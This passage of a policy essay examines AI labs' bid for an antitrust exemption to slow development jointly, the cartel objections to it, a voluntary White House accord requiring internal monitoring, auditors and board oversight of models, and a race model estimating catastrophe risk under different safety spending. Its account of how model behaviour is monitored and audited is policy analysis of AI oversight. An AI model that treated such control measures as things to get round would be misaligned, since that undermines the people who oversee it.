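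In 2026 AI companies asked for much more than guidance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Some senators tried to help by adding an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

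Opponents think an exemption could shelter a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Felstead had hoped that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, might favour new guidelines, because he had voted against withdrawing the old ones. But by September 2026 Ferguson was questioning the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The lawsuit accusing four labs of illegally agreeing to slow down dates from the same month. It alleges harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

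The objection is serious because labs could profit from a pause even if it did nothing for safety. They could spend less on research, keep charging for existing models and stop worrying about being overtaken. A genuine pause and a cartel are both easier to organise when there are few labs, so a remedy that added labs would make both harder.

An authority could look at how labs use their chips to help distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. In Gan's race model, labs that follow a common rule on pace move almost all their research compute to serving customers, which raises the share of compute used for customers from 45 to about 95 per cent. Labs that paused research but left chips idle and raised prices would look much more like a cartel. However, Gan's model does not include prices, and he does not claim to have proved that an exemption would be harmless.

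A narrow antitrust exemption for sharing warnings is easy to defend, but a broad one that let labs set the pace of AI development themselves would not be, because the companies that gained from a slowdown would also decide how long it lasted. It would be safer for a government to set the pace and order each lab to follow it.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how far companies have gone without either an exemption or an order. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI division) signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company promised four layers of control:

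1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Duball calls it self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

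The original text had no deadlines, but the companies have since accepted some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies do not have to publish the results.

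The antitrust concern comes from a promise to meet regularly and set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that such meetings may raise competition problems. Testing standards would be fairly easy to defend, but a conversation about when to release the next model would not. Ferguson is a vice-chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines, so the FTC may be unlikely to object to the meetings, but a customer could still sue.

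The accord would also be poorly suited to a separation. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it, and if Google spun off DeepMind, the new company would not be a signatory either, so the order would have to extend Google's promises to it.

Gan used his model to estimate what the accord could achieve if its audits made every lab spend more of its compute on safety. Raising each lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, but it does not slow the race. The column for customers shows the compute left after safety and capability research.

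| Compute spent on safety | Capability research | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 31% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 54% | 4% |

The labs speed up because safer development makes each month of delay less valuable to them. The period Gan studies shrinks from 18 months to about 16 under his formula. The last row is unrealistic because it leaves nothing for customers, and labs need revenue. Real labs would probably speed up less, and the extra safety work would then reduce the risk more than the table shows.

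Better safety research has a similar effect in the model. If safety research became a quarter more productive and the labs did not change their pace, the risk would fall to 63 per cent. Because the labs speed up in response, the risk falls only to 66 per cent. A remedy that adds safety spending or audits is therefore still worth having, but it would reduce the risk much less than a common rule on pace.

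### A checklist for a draft remedy

1. Who will decide how each large block of chips is used on the day after the remedy takes effect, and when the first leases end?
2. Could the new owner still pay for safety testing if its revenue fell by half?
3. Which safety staff, records and promises move with the business, and does the seller keep a copy of the models?
4. Who decides that a customer is too dangerous to serve, and would they profit from refusing a rival?
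5. Does a review come before each step that would be hard to undo?
6. Which warnings may the separated companies share, and what protects them if a customer sues?
7. Does the remedy limit the pace of development, or does it only require more safety work?
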